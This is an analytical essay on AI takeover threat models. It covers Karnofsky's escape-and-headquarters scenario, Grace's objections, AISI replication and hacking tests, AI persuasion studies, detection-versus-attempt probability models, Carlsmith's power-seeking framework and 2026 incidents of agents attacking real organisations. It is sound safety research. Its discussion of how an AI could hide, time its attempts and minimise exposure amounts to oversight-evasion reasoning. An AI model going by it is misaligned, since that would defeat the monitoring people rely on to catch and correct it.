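Three hundred million AI copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies. The number depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be only three million at first.

Humans could switch off the servers if they realised what was happening, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely. The AIs might pay people to rent property and servers for them, or trick or threaten people into doing it. They might instead stay on a company's servers and appear to be doing their normal work. From there they could make money, design weapons, build robots or break into other computers until they could overpower everyone else.

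He also considers a world where people are cautious and run very few AIs. Plenty of computing power would then be available to any AI that escaped. A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself, find a few human allies and grow from there. To outsiders, it might look like an investment firm renting computers.

The essay assumes that AIs, for whatever reason, coordinate to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky explicitly leaves the question of motive for later, but the assumption also gives the AIs a common purpose and the ability to act on it together, even when they belong to rival companies. He is right that a balance of power between companies wouldn't help if all their AIs worked together against humans, but whether they would do so is one of the main points that critics such as Kraus dispute. The essay makes a good case that hundreds of millions of hostile, united and capable AIs would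 be very dangerous, which is a separate question from how likely such a group is to form.

### Grace's counterarguments

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that being cleverer than humans would give an AI much power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can have drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because his society has accumulated knowledge over many generations and can coordinate millions of people.

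Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. She argues that if weapons like that are the work of a whole society, nobody should expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to build better ones by itself.

This is a strong objection to stories about a single brilliant AI, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's argument, which involves a society of AIs. Grace allows for this, saying that what AIs can do probably depends on their total cognitive labour and on how much of it they direct at their own goals instead of the tasks people gave them. If Karnofsky's 300 million copies could secretly spend 1% of their effort on a takeover, that would be equivalent to three million full-time workers. At 0.01%, it would be 30,000, fewer than worked on the Manhattan Project.

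Grace also points out that people get much of their power from what society lets them do. An AI might not be able to own property, vote or hold office, and the money it earned would normally go to its owners. People might avoid giving it important jobs because they couldn't be sure of its goals. People would also have AI tools of their own, so the fair comparison is between an AI that pursues goals and a human with the best available tools, rather than an unaided human.

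She thinks some tasks, such as noughts and crosses or long-range weather forecasting, may have little "headroom", or room to do better than humans already do. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but says this is an open question for the tasks that matter. She also notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, a modest advantage that she takes as evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power.

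The earnings comparison is the weakest of these points, because Karnofsky's argument relies mostly on an AI's ability to make a million copies of itself, which a person with a high IQ can't do. The point about permissions is better, but it describes a choice that people could change. Grace says that AIs might take power in the long run and considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she rejects great confidence in it. Her arguments count mostly against plans in which an AI slightly better than humans wins quickly.

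### Tests of copying and hacking

Both of Karnofsky's versions depend on AIs finding computers where they can run safely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the skills this requires. Its RepliBench tests measure whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. They divide this ability into four parts: getting money and computing power, copying the model's weights out, running them on new machines, and staying there for a long time. AISI ran the tests in isolated environments, often with simulated services such as cloud providers and payment systems. In early results, models could rent servers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks.

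AISI published its first overview of two years of testing in December 2025. Leading models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% in late 2023, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI also reported that several of the skills needed for self-replication were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments.

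RepliBench gives stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. If it breaks self-replication into the right parts, a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate itself. But AISI says that passing every part doesn't guarantee that a model could replicate itself. Some presentations of takeover risk are less careful about this, such as TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, a page on a website that tracks dangerous capabilities. It tells one of many possible stories and claims that such takeovers become possible once AIs have the capabilities it lists. An AI with all of them might still lack access to the systems it needed, or face defenders who had prepared for it.

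AISI's network tests require a model to complete a whole attack. In "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a simulated company network by completing 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

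Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. But if all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of completing the attack would mean a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and a 60% chance would mean 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the chance of completing the attack, so a plan with many steps can go from hopeless to practical without any dramatic new ability.

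The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so a model could fail seven times out of ten without consequence. In a real takeover attempt, people might notice the first failure, and the real incidents of 2026 involving AI agents are better evidence about that risk. The tests do suggest that breaking into poorly defended systems is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models, which makes Karnofsky's worry about weak security more realistic than it was in 2022.

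### A trial in a biology laboratory

Physical work is harder to test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

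The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though even this could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined the results in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

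The trial provided little evidence on the main question because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. People with AI tended to get further through each task and asked for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells or careful technique look like.

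AISI's results are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. However, the improvement in completing experiments could still be much smaller than the improvement in planning them.

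The trial tested one way for an AI to get physical work done, by guiding untrained people. An AI with money could hire trained ones. Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory, and they didn't have to obtain materials from outside or combine the tasks into one continuous process. The trial is good evidence that a high score on biology questions doesn't translate directly into laboratory results, but it doesn't show how much better newer models would do.

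### How persuasive AI is

RAND's team and Karnofsky both expect an AI to need people's help. The best evidence on whether it could get that help comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human.

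AI moved people's views by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

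The AI lost this lead when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, and it was then only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead seems to have come mainly from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation instead of 12. People were bad at telling which claims were false, and the inaccurate ones were about as persuasive as the accurate ones.

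This bears on Grace's question about headroom. The AI had an advantage in quantity, which a large population of AIs would have plenty of. If it had instead found arguments nobody could resist, it would have kept its lead when it slowed down.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6. But when the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

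Persuading an engineer to hide an AI's servers for years would be much harder than persuading a stranger to give away some pennies. The engineer could lose their job or go to prison, and they would have to keep agreeing to help. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people had volunteered for the conversations, and that an AI in the real world might not be able to reach the people it wanted to persuade. But an AI could use methods that the experiment didn't include, such as talking to the same person every day, paying them, blackmailing them or lying about what the servers were for. It might need only a handful of helpers, though everyone it approached could report it.

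### What thinking faster can't speed up

Even an AI that was excellent at hacking and persuasion would have to wait for some things. Suppose a project would take humans T years, and a fraction f of that time is thinking while the rest is physical work. If an AI thinks k times as fast, the project takes

T × [(1 − f) + f/k]

If half of a ten-year project is thinking, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish it in a little over five years. Thinking a million times as fast would save hardly any more time, because the five years of physical work would remain. Grace describes a similar pattern as one possibility if AIs have little headroom. In that case, after a brief golden age, science would move very fast only in fields where thinking was the main obstacle, and she doesn't count medicine among them.

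A clever enough AI could shorten the physical part too. It might learn more from each experiment, replace some with simulations or run many at once. If it needed only a fifth of the experiments, the five years would become one. How much time it could save depends on the technology, and this is one reason people disagree so much about the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's stories. Running many experiments at once would also take more laboratories, equipment and workers, which the AI would have to obtain.

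Manufacturing has similar limits. RAND's team thought geoengineering would require an AI to organise large-scale chemical production while hiding its purpose. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need enough robots or weapons to defeat everyone else. An AI might produce the designs quickly, but somebody would still have to mine the materials, build the factories and supply the electricity.

AIs also need people to keep their computers running. RAND's team judged that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that still needed human workers would therefore destroy itself if it killed everyone. This dependence gives some protection against sudden extinction, but much less against takeover, because an AI in control could keep the workers alive. It would need a lasting hold over them, because its control would still be reversible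 if the people who run the power stations could force it to give in by stopping work.

### Letting humans build it

All of these limits apply only if the AI has to create what it lacks. Karnofsky argues that humans will provide most of it because doing so is profitable. He expects them to run huge numbers of AIs, use them to make important decisions in companies, and give them robots and perhaps military drones to operate. AIs that wanted to take over could behave well in the meantime. He compares them to a population that doesn't revolt against its government until it has a real chance of winning. He thinks AIs would occasionally cause trouble, but not enough to make the whole world stop using them.

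The best reply to the physical objections is that robots able to maintain a data centre would be profitable for ordinary businesses, so the AI wouldn't have to design them in secret or persuade anyone to build them.

But an AI that waits for an opportunity must still exist, and still have the same aims, when the opportunity arrives. Developers often retrain or replace their models. If there were a 20% chance each year that this removed an AI's hidden aims, those aims would have only about an 11% chance of surviving ten years (0.8¹⁰). An AI might avoid this by passing its aims to its successors, as Agent 4 does in *AI 2027*, but it would have to influence their training. If new models kept developing similar aims by themselves, no single AI would have to survive, but humans would also have more chances to study the problem.

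An AI that waits for people to hand over control, rather than building its own means of takeover, also depends on what they decide. They might keep weapons under human control, require factories to work without AI, or preserve the ability to take back decisions, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend. Economic pressure makes some of these precautions expensive, and people may not take them, but they can still influence how much they hand over.

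### The requirements that recur

The table compares extinction with four routes to takeover. The extinction column follows RAND's findings, and the other entries are rough judgements based on the arguments above. Some requirements apply to every route, although an AI may be able to meet a given requirement in several ways.

| Requirement | Cyberattack | Persuasion | New weapons | Gradual economic control | Killing everyone | Where it recurs |
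|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that wants the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the last stage | Yes | Everywhere |
| Computers that people can't or won't switch off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everywhere |
| People or robots to do physical work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only robots by the end | Everywhere |
| A lasting hold over living people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | All routes to takeover |
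| Persuading or deceiving people | Usually | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes | Nearly everywhere |
| Breaking into protected systems | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Some routes |
| New experiments or large-scale manufacturing | No | No | Yes | No, if people build what it needs | Usually | Weapons and extinction |
| Running without any people | No | No | No | No | Yes | Extinction only |

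## How the risk of exposure changes the number of plans worth trying

The formula for independent plans, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes that a failed plan doesn't make the others less likely to succeed. Even after ninety-nine failures, an AI's hundredth plan would be as likely to succeed as its first. The Irish Republican Army made a similar point in October 1984, when it said after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always.

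Bejtlich (2009), who teaches computer security, describes the same worry among people who protect computer networks in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. In the defender's dilemma, an intruder needs to break into only one machine to compromise a whole organisation. Bejtlich adds an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start responding. Someone who breaks into ten machines has ten chances to find something valuable, but also leaves traces on ten machines.

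Another TaoSecurity post, *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), argues that intruders generally can't hide perfectly, continuously and for ever. It concedes that short, small intrusions are harder to detect, but they do less damage. It is equally sceptical that defenders could learn enough about an intruder to detect everything automatically.

Both dilemmas leave out what happens after a failure or a detection. The IRA could try again because one failure didn't finish it, and noticing an intruder only starts a response, which may come too late. The outcome of an AI's plans therefore also depends on d, the chance that humans discover a plan and recognise what it is (exposure), and on r, the chance that an exposure brings a response that stops the remaining plans in time.

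### Plans tried one after another

Suppose an AI tries its plans in turn and each succeeds with probability p. When a plan fails, there is a chance d that humans discover it and shut the AI down for good. If nobody notices, the AI is back where it started and can try again. Its overall chance of success, P, is therefore

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

which gives

P = p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 5% and d = 20%, an AI with an unlimited supply of plans has a 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%, chance of success. On average, it gets about four attempts before it succeeds or is exposed.

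| Number of plans available | If nobody ever notices a failure | If humans notice 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 21% |

In this model, extra plans never lower the AI's chance of success, but they soon add almost nothing to it. The total chance of success, P, is never more than p/d, where p is each plan's chance of success and d is the chance that humans notice a failure. If humans notice a fifth of failures, even an unlimited number of plans can't make the AI more than five times as likely to succeed as it would be with one. So if each plan has a 0.1% chance, the total stays below 0.5%.

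The result depends heavily on d, the share of failures that humans notice. The AI's chance of success rises to 84% if they notice only 1% of failures and falls to under 10% if they notice half. It depends just as much on r, the share of exposures that lead to a response that stops the AI, because d × r then replaces d in the calculation. If d is 20% and r is 25%, d × r is 5% and the AI's chance is about 51%.

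### Plans prepared together

An AI could also prepare all its plans at once, which would leave humans less time to react between attempts. But humans might then discover a plan during the preparations, before it or any of the others had taken effect. Suppose that each plan has a chance d of exposure at this stage, and that each exposure has a chance r of bringing a response that stops everything. The AI succeeds if no such response comes and at least one plan works:

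P = (1 − dr)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The first part shrinks as the number of plans, n, grows, because every plan gives humans another chance to find out. The second part is the familiar formula for many plans, which grows with n.

| Number of plans | No exposure | d = 20%, every exposure brings a response | d = 20%, a quarter of exposures bring a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 19% | 7.6% | 15% |
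| 13 | 49% | 2.7% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.7% | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 0% | 0.6% |

If every exposure brings a response, the AI does best with four plans, which give it a 7.6% chance of success. Its chance is lower with twenty plans than with one. If only a quarter of exposures bring a response, it does best with 13 or 14 plans, which give it about a 25% chance.

The best number also depends on how good the plans are. The next table keeps d × r at 20% and varies p:

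| Chance that each plan works if not stopped | Best number of plans | Chance of success with that number | With 20 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 4 | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 48% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 1 | 72% | 1.2% |

An AI with excellent plans has little reason to try many, because a second plan adds more danger than opportunity. An AI with poor plans gains more from trying several, but at this level of exposure, even the best number of plans only about doubles its chance of success compared with one. In general, one plan beats two whenever d × r is greater than (1 − p) / (2 − p). For plans with a 5% chance of success, this threshold is about 49%.

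Defenders of the argument from many plans can reply that a superintelligence would rarely get caught. If d × r were 1% and each plan had a 5% chance of success, the AI would do best with about 35 plans, which would give it a 59% chance of taking over. Trying many plans at once is therefore a good strategy only for an AI that humans almost never catch or almost never stop. Whether an AI could manage that depends on its abilities relative to those of the people watching it, and a long list of plans is not evidence that it could.

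### What changes if the plans are not independent

Both models assume that the plans succeed or fail independently, that humans discover each one independently, and that each exposure carries a separate chance of provoking a response. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

If the plans share requirements, extra ones add less to the AI's chance of success but may still add to its risk of exposure. In the extreme case, where either all the plans work or none does, a second plan doesn't raise the chance of success at all, so it isn't worth any added risk.

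Shared causes of exposure help the AI instead. Suppose that humans discover either all twenty plans or none, because all the evidence is in one place, and that the chance of discovery is still 20%. Trying all twenty plans is then no more likely to expose the AI than trying one. If the plans' chances of success remain independent, the AI's overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.64, or about 51%, instead of 0.7%.

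The result also depends on what r means. In the model, r = 25% means that humans respond to a random quarter of exposures, so after many exposures a response is almost certain. But the 25% could instead express uncertainty about whether humans would respond at all, with a 75% chance that they would ignore every exposure and a 25% chance that they would act on the first. A government that ignores one exposed plan because it doesn't take AI risk seriously may well ignore the next for the same reason. On this reading, twenty plans would give the AI about a 48% chance of success, compared with 23% in the table, and a hundred plans would give it about 75%.

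On the other hand, a second warning may be easier to recognise than the first, and people who dismissed one strange incident might investigate after three. In that case r would rise with each exposure, and trying many plans would be even riskier for the AI. Humans might also respond only partly, closing one route but leaving others open. Because the models treat a response as all or nothing, they overestimate the effect of any weak measure that counts as a response, and they leave out the benefit of measures that only make the remaining plans harder.

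### How long people keep secrets

Nobody has measured d for an AI's plans, but there have been attempts to estimate something similar for human conspiracies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each of N conspirators has the same small chance of giving the secret away in any year, whether by accident or on purpose. One leak is enough to expose the conspiracy. If that yearly chance is k, the chance of exposure within t years is

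L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − k)ᴺ])

For a small group and a short period, this is close to k × N × t, so doubling the number of people or years roughly doubles the risk.

Grimes estimated k from three real scandals, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did:

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance of a leak, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
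| The US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He then used the lowest figure, to be generous to conspirators. To keep the risk of exposure below 5%, a conspiracy could have about 2,500 members if it had to last five years, and only 125 if it had to last a century. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the Moon landing was fake, the chance of exposure within 3.7 years would have been 95%.

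Critics soon noticed that, for groups that shrink as members die, the original equation made the chance that a secret had already come out fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation and noted that the results for groups of constant size stayed the same. A critic in Little Atoms agreed that the main conclusion still made sense, but called the model a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments*, another critic complained that the conclusions survived only because Grimes had not tested the model over periods long enough for deaths to matter.

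Another odd feature of the model is that the choice of time unit affects its results for large groups, though it makes little difference for small ones. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used essentially the same leak rate but counted time in weeks, and found that a conspiracy of 886,640 drug company workers would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The same formula gives about 160 weeks if time is counted in years. This is because the part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the model never allows more than one expected leak per unit of time, whatever the unit is.

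Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) raises more basic objections. All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did. The cases also differ greatly from one another, and Grimes counted whole workforces instead of the people who were in a position to know. Overcounting makes each person in the three scandals look better at keeping secrets than they were, but it also makes a faked Moon landing look much harder to hide. Hagen suggests that perhaps only a few hundred people would have needed to know. For 300 people over 50 years, the chance of exposure is about 6% with Grimes's lowest leak rate and 97% with the rate from the FBI case, so the model alone can't settle whether the secret would have come out.

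Hagen also separates exposure from failure. Many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their aim, and people may hear about a conspiracy without believing it or doing anything. Grimes's own cases support this. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the problems at the FBI, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals for years. We can therefore learn little about r from an estimate of how quickly information gets out. Such an estimate may not even measure d, because humans have to recognise a plan as well as see evidence of it.

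### Copies of one system as conspirators

In Grimes's model, people leak independently. One official may have a bad conscience, another may want money, and a third may leave a document on a train. Copies of one AI have the same weights, so if one copy would never deliberately reveal a plan, the others may never do so either. It would therefore be a mistake to count a million copies as a million conspirators in his formula.

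Suppose there are 1,000 copies and each has a 1% chance of revealing the plan in a given year. If those chances are independent, exposure that year is almost certain. If either all the copies would reveal it or none would, the chance is still 1%. The number of copies alone is almost no evidence of which case is closer to the truth.

However, the copies would not behave identically. They would do different work, receive different instructions and talk to different people, so a situation that made one copy reveal something might never arise for another. Accidental leaks would also become more likely as activity grew, even if every copy wanted to keep the secret. The copies might need to exchange information to coordinate, which would create more evidence.

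Shared weights can also make a conspiracy easier to expose and stop. Developers who became suspicious of one copy could study it in thousands of tests, and anything they learned about its aims would probably apply to the rest. Investigators can't do this with a human conspirator. The developers could then retrain or withdraw many copies at once, if they still controlled the computers.

Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which may be the greater danger for an AI. A company can record what its systems do, and customers, banks and governments may notice effects that the company misses. His formula applies better to any human helpers, who would be ordinary conspirators, than to copies of the AI. But the helpers would have less to reveal if the AI deceived them about its purpose.

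### Choosing many plans, one plan or none

An AI that understood these risks would not necessarily try as many plans as it could think of. In a later series of essays on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith examines when it would be rational for an AI to try to gain power. He thinks people too often stop after showing that power would be useful to the AI, and that some of his own earlier work was too vague about this.

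His framework compares the AI's best option for seeking power with its best alternative, such as continuing to do its job. The comparison depends on the AI's chance of success and on four things about its motives:

- how satisfied it would be with the alternative
- how much it values the power it would gain
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how much it dislikes the result of a failed attempt

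Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether she should try depends on how much she likes her job, how badly she wants money she would have to spend while on the run, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

A simplified version of the framework fits in one line. If S is the value the AI places on success, after subtracting what it dislikes about the path there, F is the value of failure and B is the value of its best alternative, it will make an attempt only if its chance of success is greater than

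(B − F) / (S − F)

An AI that values a successful takeover at 1, continuing to work for humans at 0.2 and failure at 0 would try only if its chance of success were above 20%. In the earlier example with plans prepared together, its best chance was 7.6% if every exposure brought a response, so it would not try. If only a quarter of exposures brought a response, its best chance was about 25%, so it would try. More reliable responses can therefore deter an AI from making an attempt at all. If the AI valued failure at −0.5 instead of 0, it would need a chance above about 47% and would not try in either case.

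Under this framework, developers can reduce the danger by trying to shape what an AI wants or by changing what it can gain by seeking power. Carlsmith calls these motivation control and option control. He notes that societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Raising d or r is a form of option control. It doesn't require anyone to give an AI perfect values, but it has less effect on an AI that has nothing to lose.

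Having many workable plans can matter even to an AI that tries only one. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover usually concerns an AI that could take over very easily in a great many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider the risk of failure, and it can choose a plan that fits whatever scruples it has. For example, an AI that refuses to kill might find a plan that requires only persuasion.

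An AI risks exposure much less by considering many plans than by carrying them all out. Suppose it thinks of twenty plans, of which one has a 50% chance of working and the others 5% each, and preparing any plan brings a 20% chance that the plan is exposed and stopped. Its chance of success is 40% (0.5 × 0.8) if it can identify the best plan, but about 6% if it picks at random. The argument from many plans is easier to defend if the AI picks the best one than if it tries them all, but the AI must then be able to judge untested plans accurately. The plan that looks best on a long list may be the one whose difficulties the AI has most underestimated.

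Carlsmith thinks that AIs without such an overwhelming advantage face more complicated trade-offs, and that humans might get a lot of useful work out of them. A commenter on an earlier essay about the same framework, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, doubts that the calculation would favour humans for an AI capable enough to help build its successors. The commenter argues that people could reward such an AI fairly only if they could check its work, and finds none of the proposed ways of checking very promising. This objection mainly concerns B, the value of cooperating. Even an AI with a modest chance of takeover might try if it expected to gain little by cooperating.

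### Waiting, and the pressure from rivals

An AI with a poor chance today might wait for a better one. Whether this makes sense depends on how quickly its chance improves and on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose its chance of success grows by a fraction g each year, and there is a yearly chance h that humans discover its aims or replace it. Ignoring the cost of delay, waiting another year improves its prospects if

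(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1

If h is 10% and the AI's chance of success doubles each year, the AI does better to wait. If h is the same but that chance grows by only 8% a year, it does better to act now, provided that acting now beats cooperating.

Rival AIs make waiting riskier. If many powerful systems each want to control the future for different purposes, only one can fully succeed. Each new system then threatens the existing ones as well as humanity, and waiting could end in a fight among many AIs. Even two versions of the same product might be enemies if developers changed the second version's goals. The older version could expect to be replaced, so it would have a reason to act while it still could.

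In a simple model of this situation, an AI has to defeat humanity and then win a contest in which every AI has an equal chance. Its overall chance of success is therefore its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs. If it starts alone with a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and that chance doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, its overall chance peaks at about 6% after seven years, just as victory over humanity becomes certain. If instead its chance of defeating humanity grows by half every year while the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls from the start, so it does best to attack immediately, with a 1% chance of success.

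The AIs that improve most slowly would therefore be the most likely to attack early, and most of them would fail. Their attempts would give humans a long series of warnings. Rivals might also report one another's plans, either to win people's trust or to remove a competitor. The long, quiet build-up by one AI that many takeover stories describe would become much less likely.

However, this argument works only for a narrow range of AIs. Under Carlsmith's framework, even if a system considers failure no worse than getting nothing, it will accept a 1% chance of success only if it values the alternative less than 1% as much as success. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and expects humans to delete it next week might meet this condition, but one that cares about several things, including some it can get by cooperating, probably wouldn't.

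Rival AIs might also bargain. Two systems that want different kinds of paperclip could agree to make some of each, and both might prefer this to a fight that either could lose. The agreement would be hard to keep if each side expected the other to break it after becoming stronger. AIs might be better than governments at proving what they intend, or just better at deceiving each other. If they did cooperate, humans would face several systems that pooled their abilities and had no need to rush.

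The number of rivals also matters. If only a handful of companies can afford to build powerful AIs, an AI may have time to wait. If one system gains an overwhelming lead within months, later rivals won't affect whether it waits.

### Whether humanity gets only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares think that failures by weak AIs would not be enough to save us. In a passage of their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, they call the gap between "before and after" the central difficulty. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

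Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They place AIs on a continuum from powerless to able to take over the world with ease. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off, but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through this middle region, where AIs could resist control in some circumstances but not others, and they expect people to notice and correct problems during that period. They compare this to using genetic engineering to make humans smarter over many generations, which they argue would give people many chances to notice danger before the enhanced humans could overpower everyone else.

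They also point out that language models became much easier to control and much better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it in later versions, without finding a single solution to alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to dragons that somebody hopes to enslave. They argue that how quickly the dragons grew up wouldn't matter much, because once fully grown they would agree to kill their owner. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up more slowly would make them safer.

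Even if AIs improve very gradually, there must be a first time at which a takeover attempt would succeed, if one ever would. Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn before then, but no second chance afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the last lesson has to come before the first successful attempt, and Barnett and colleagues are right that there could be many lessons. These two points are compatible, so the disagreement that matters is over whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones.

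A small change to the model of successive attempts shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the first attempt has a 5% chance of success and that there are five attempts in all, by the same AI or by successive ones:

| After each failure | Chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| Humans learn enough to halve the next attempt's chance | 9% |
| Nothing changes | 23% |
| AIs improve enough to double the next attempt's chance | 92% |

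Barnett and colleagues in effect expect something like the first row, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to the last. All three rows begin with the same weak attempt. A visible failure is reassuring only if people learn from it faster than AIs improve.

People can learn from failed attempts only if AIs make them. If an AI judges its chances well and waits until they are at least 60%, its first attempt has at most a 40% chance of failing. An AI that tries with a 1% chance will almost certainly fail and give people something to study. Early failures are therefore most likely to come from systems that are reckless, desperate or wrong about their own abilities. A patient AI with good judgement might give no such warning, although people might still discover its preparations or find signs of its aims through research.

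The record of language models is good evidence that developers can fix many problems they can see, such as a model that flatters users or ignores instructions. It is weaker evidence that they can fix a problem a system has reason to hide, because good behaviour might mean either that they fixed the problem or that the system learned when to hide it. There would be less uncertainty if developers sometimes caught systems trying to gain power, fixed the cause, and then found that more capable systems no longer tried even when they had a real opportunity.

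## What the 2026 agent incidents show about parallel attempts and discovery

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. None of these agents was attempting a takeover, but the incidents provide real data on three things that were only assumptions in the models of exposure: how many agents work together, how long people take to find out, and what people do next.

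### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

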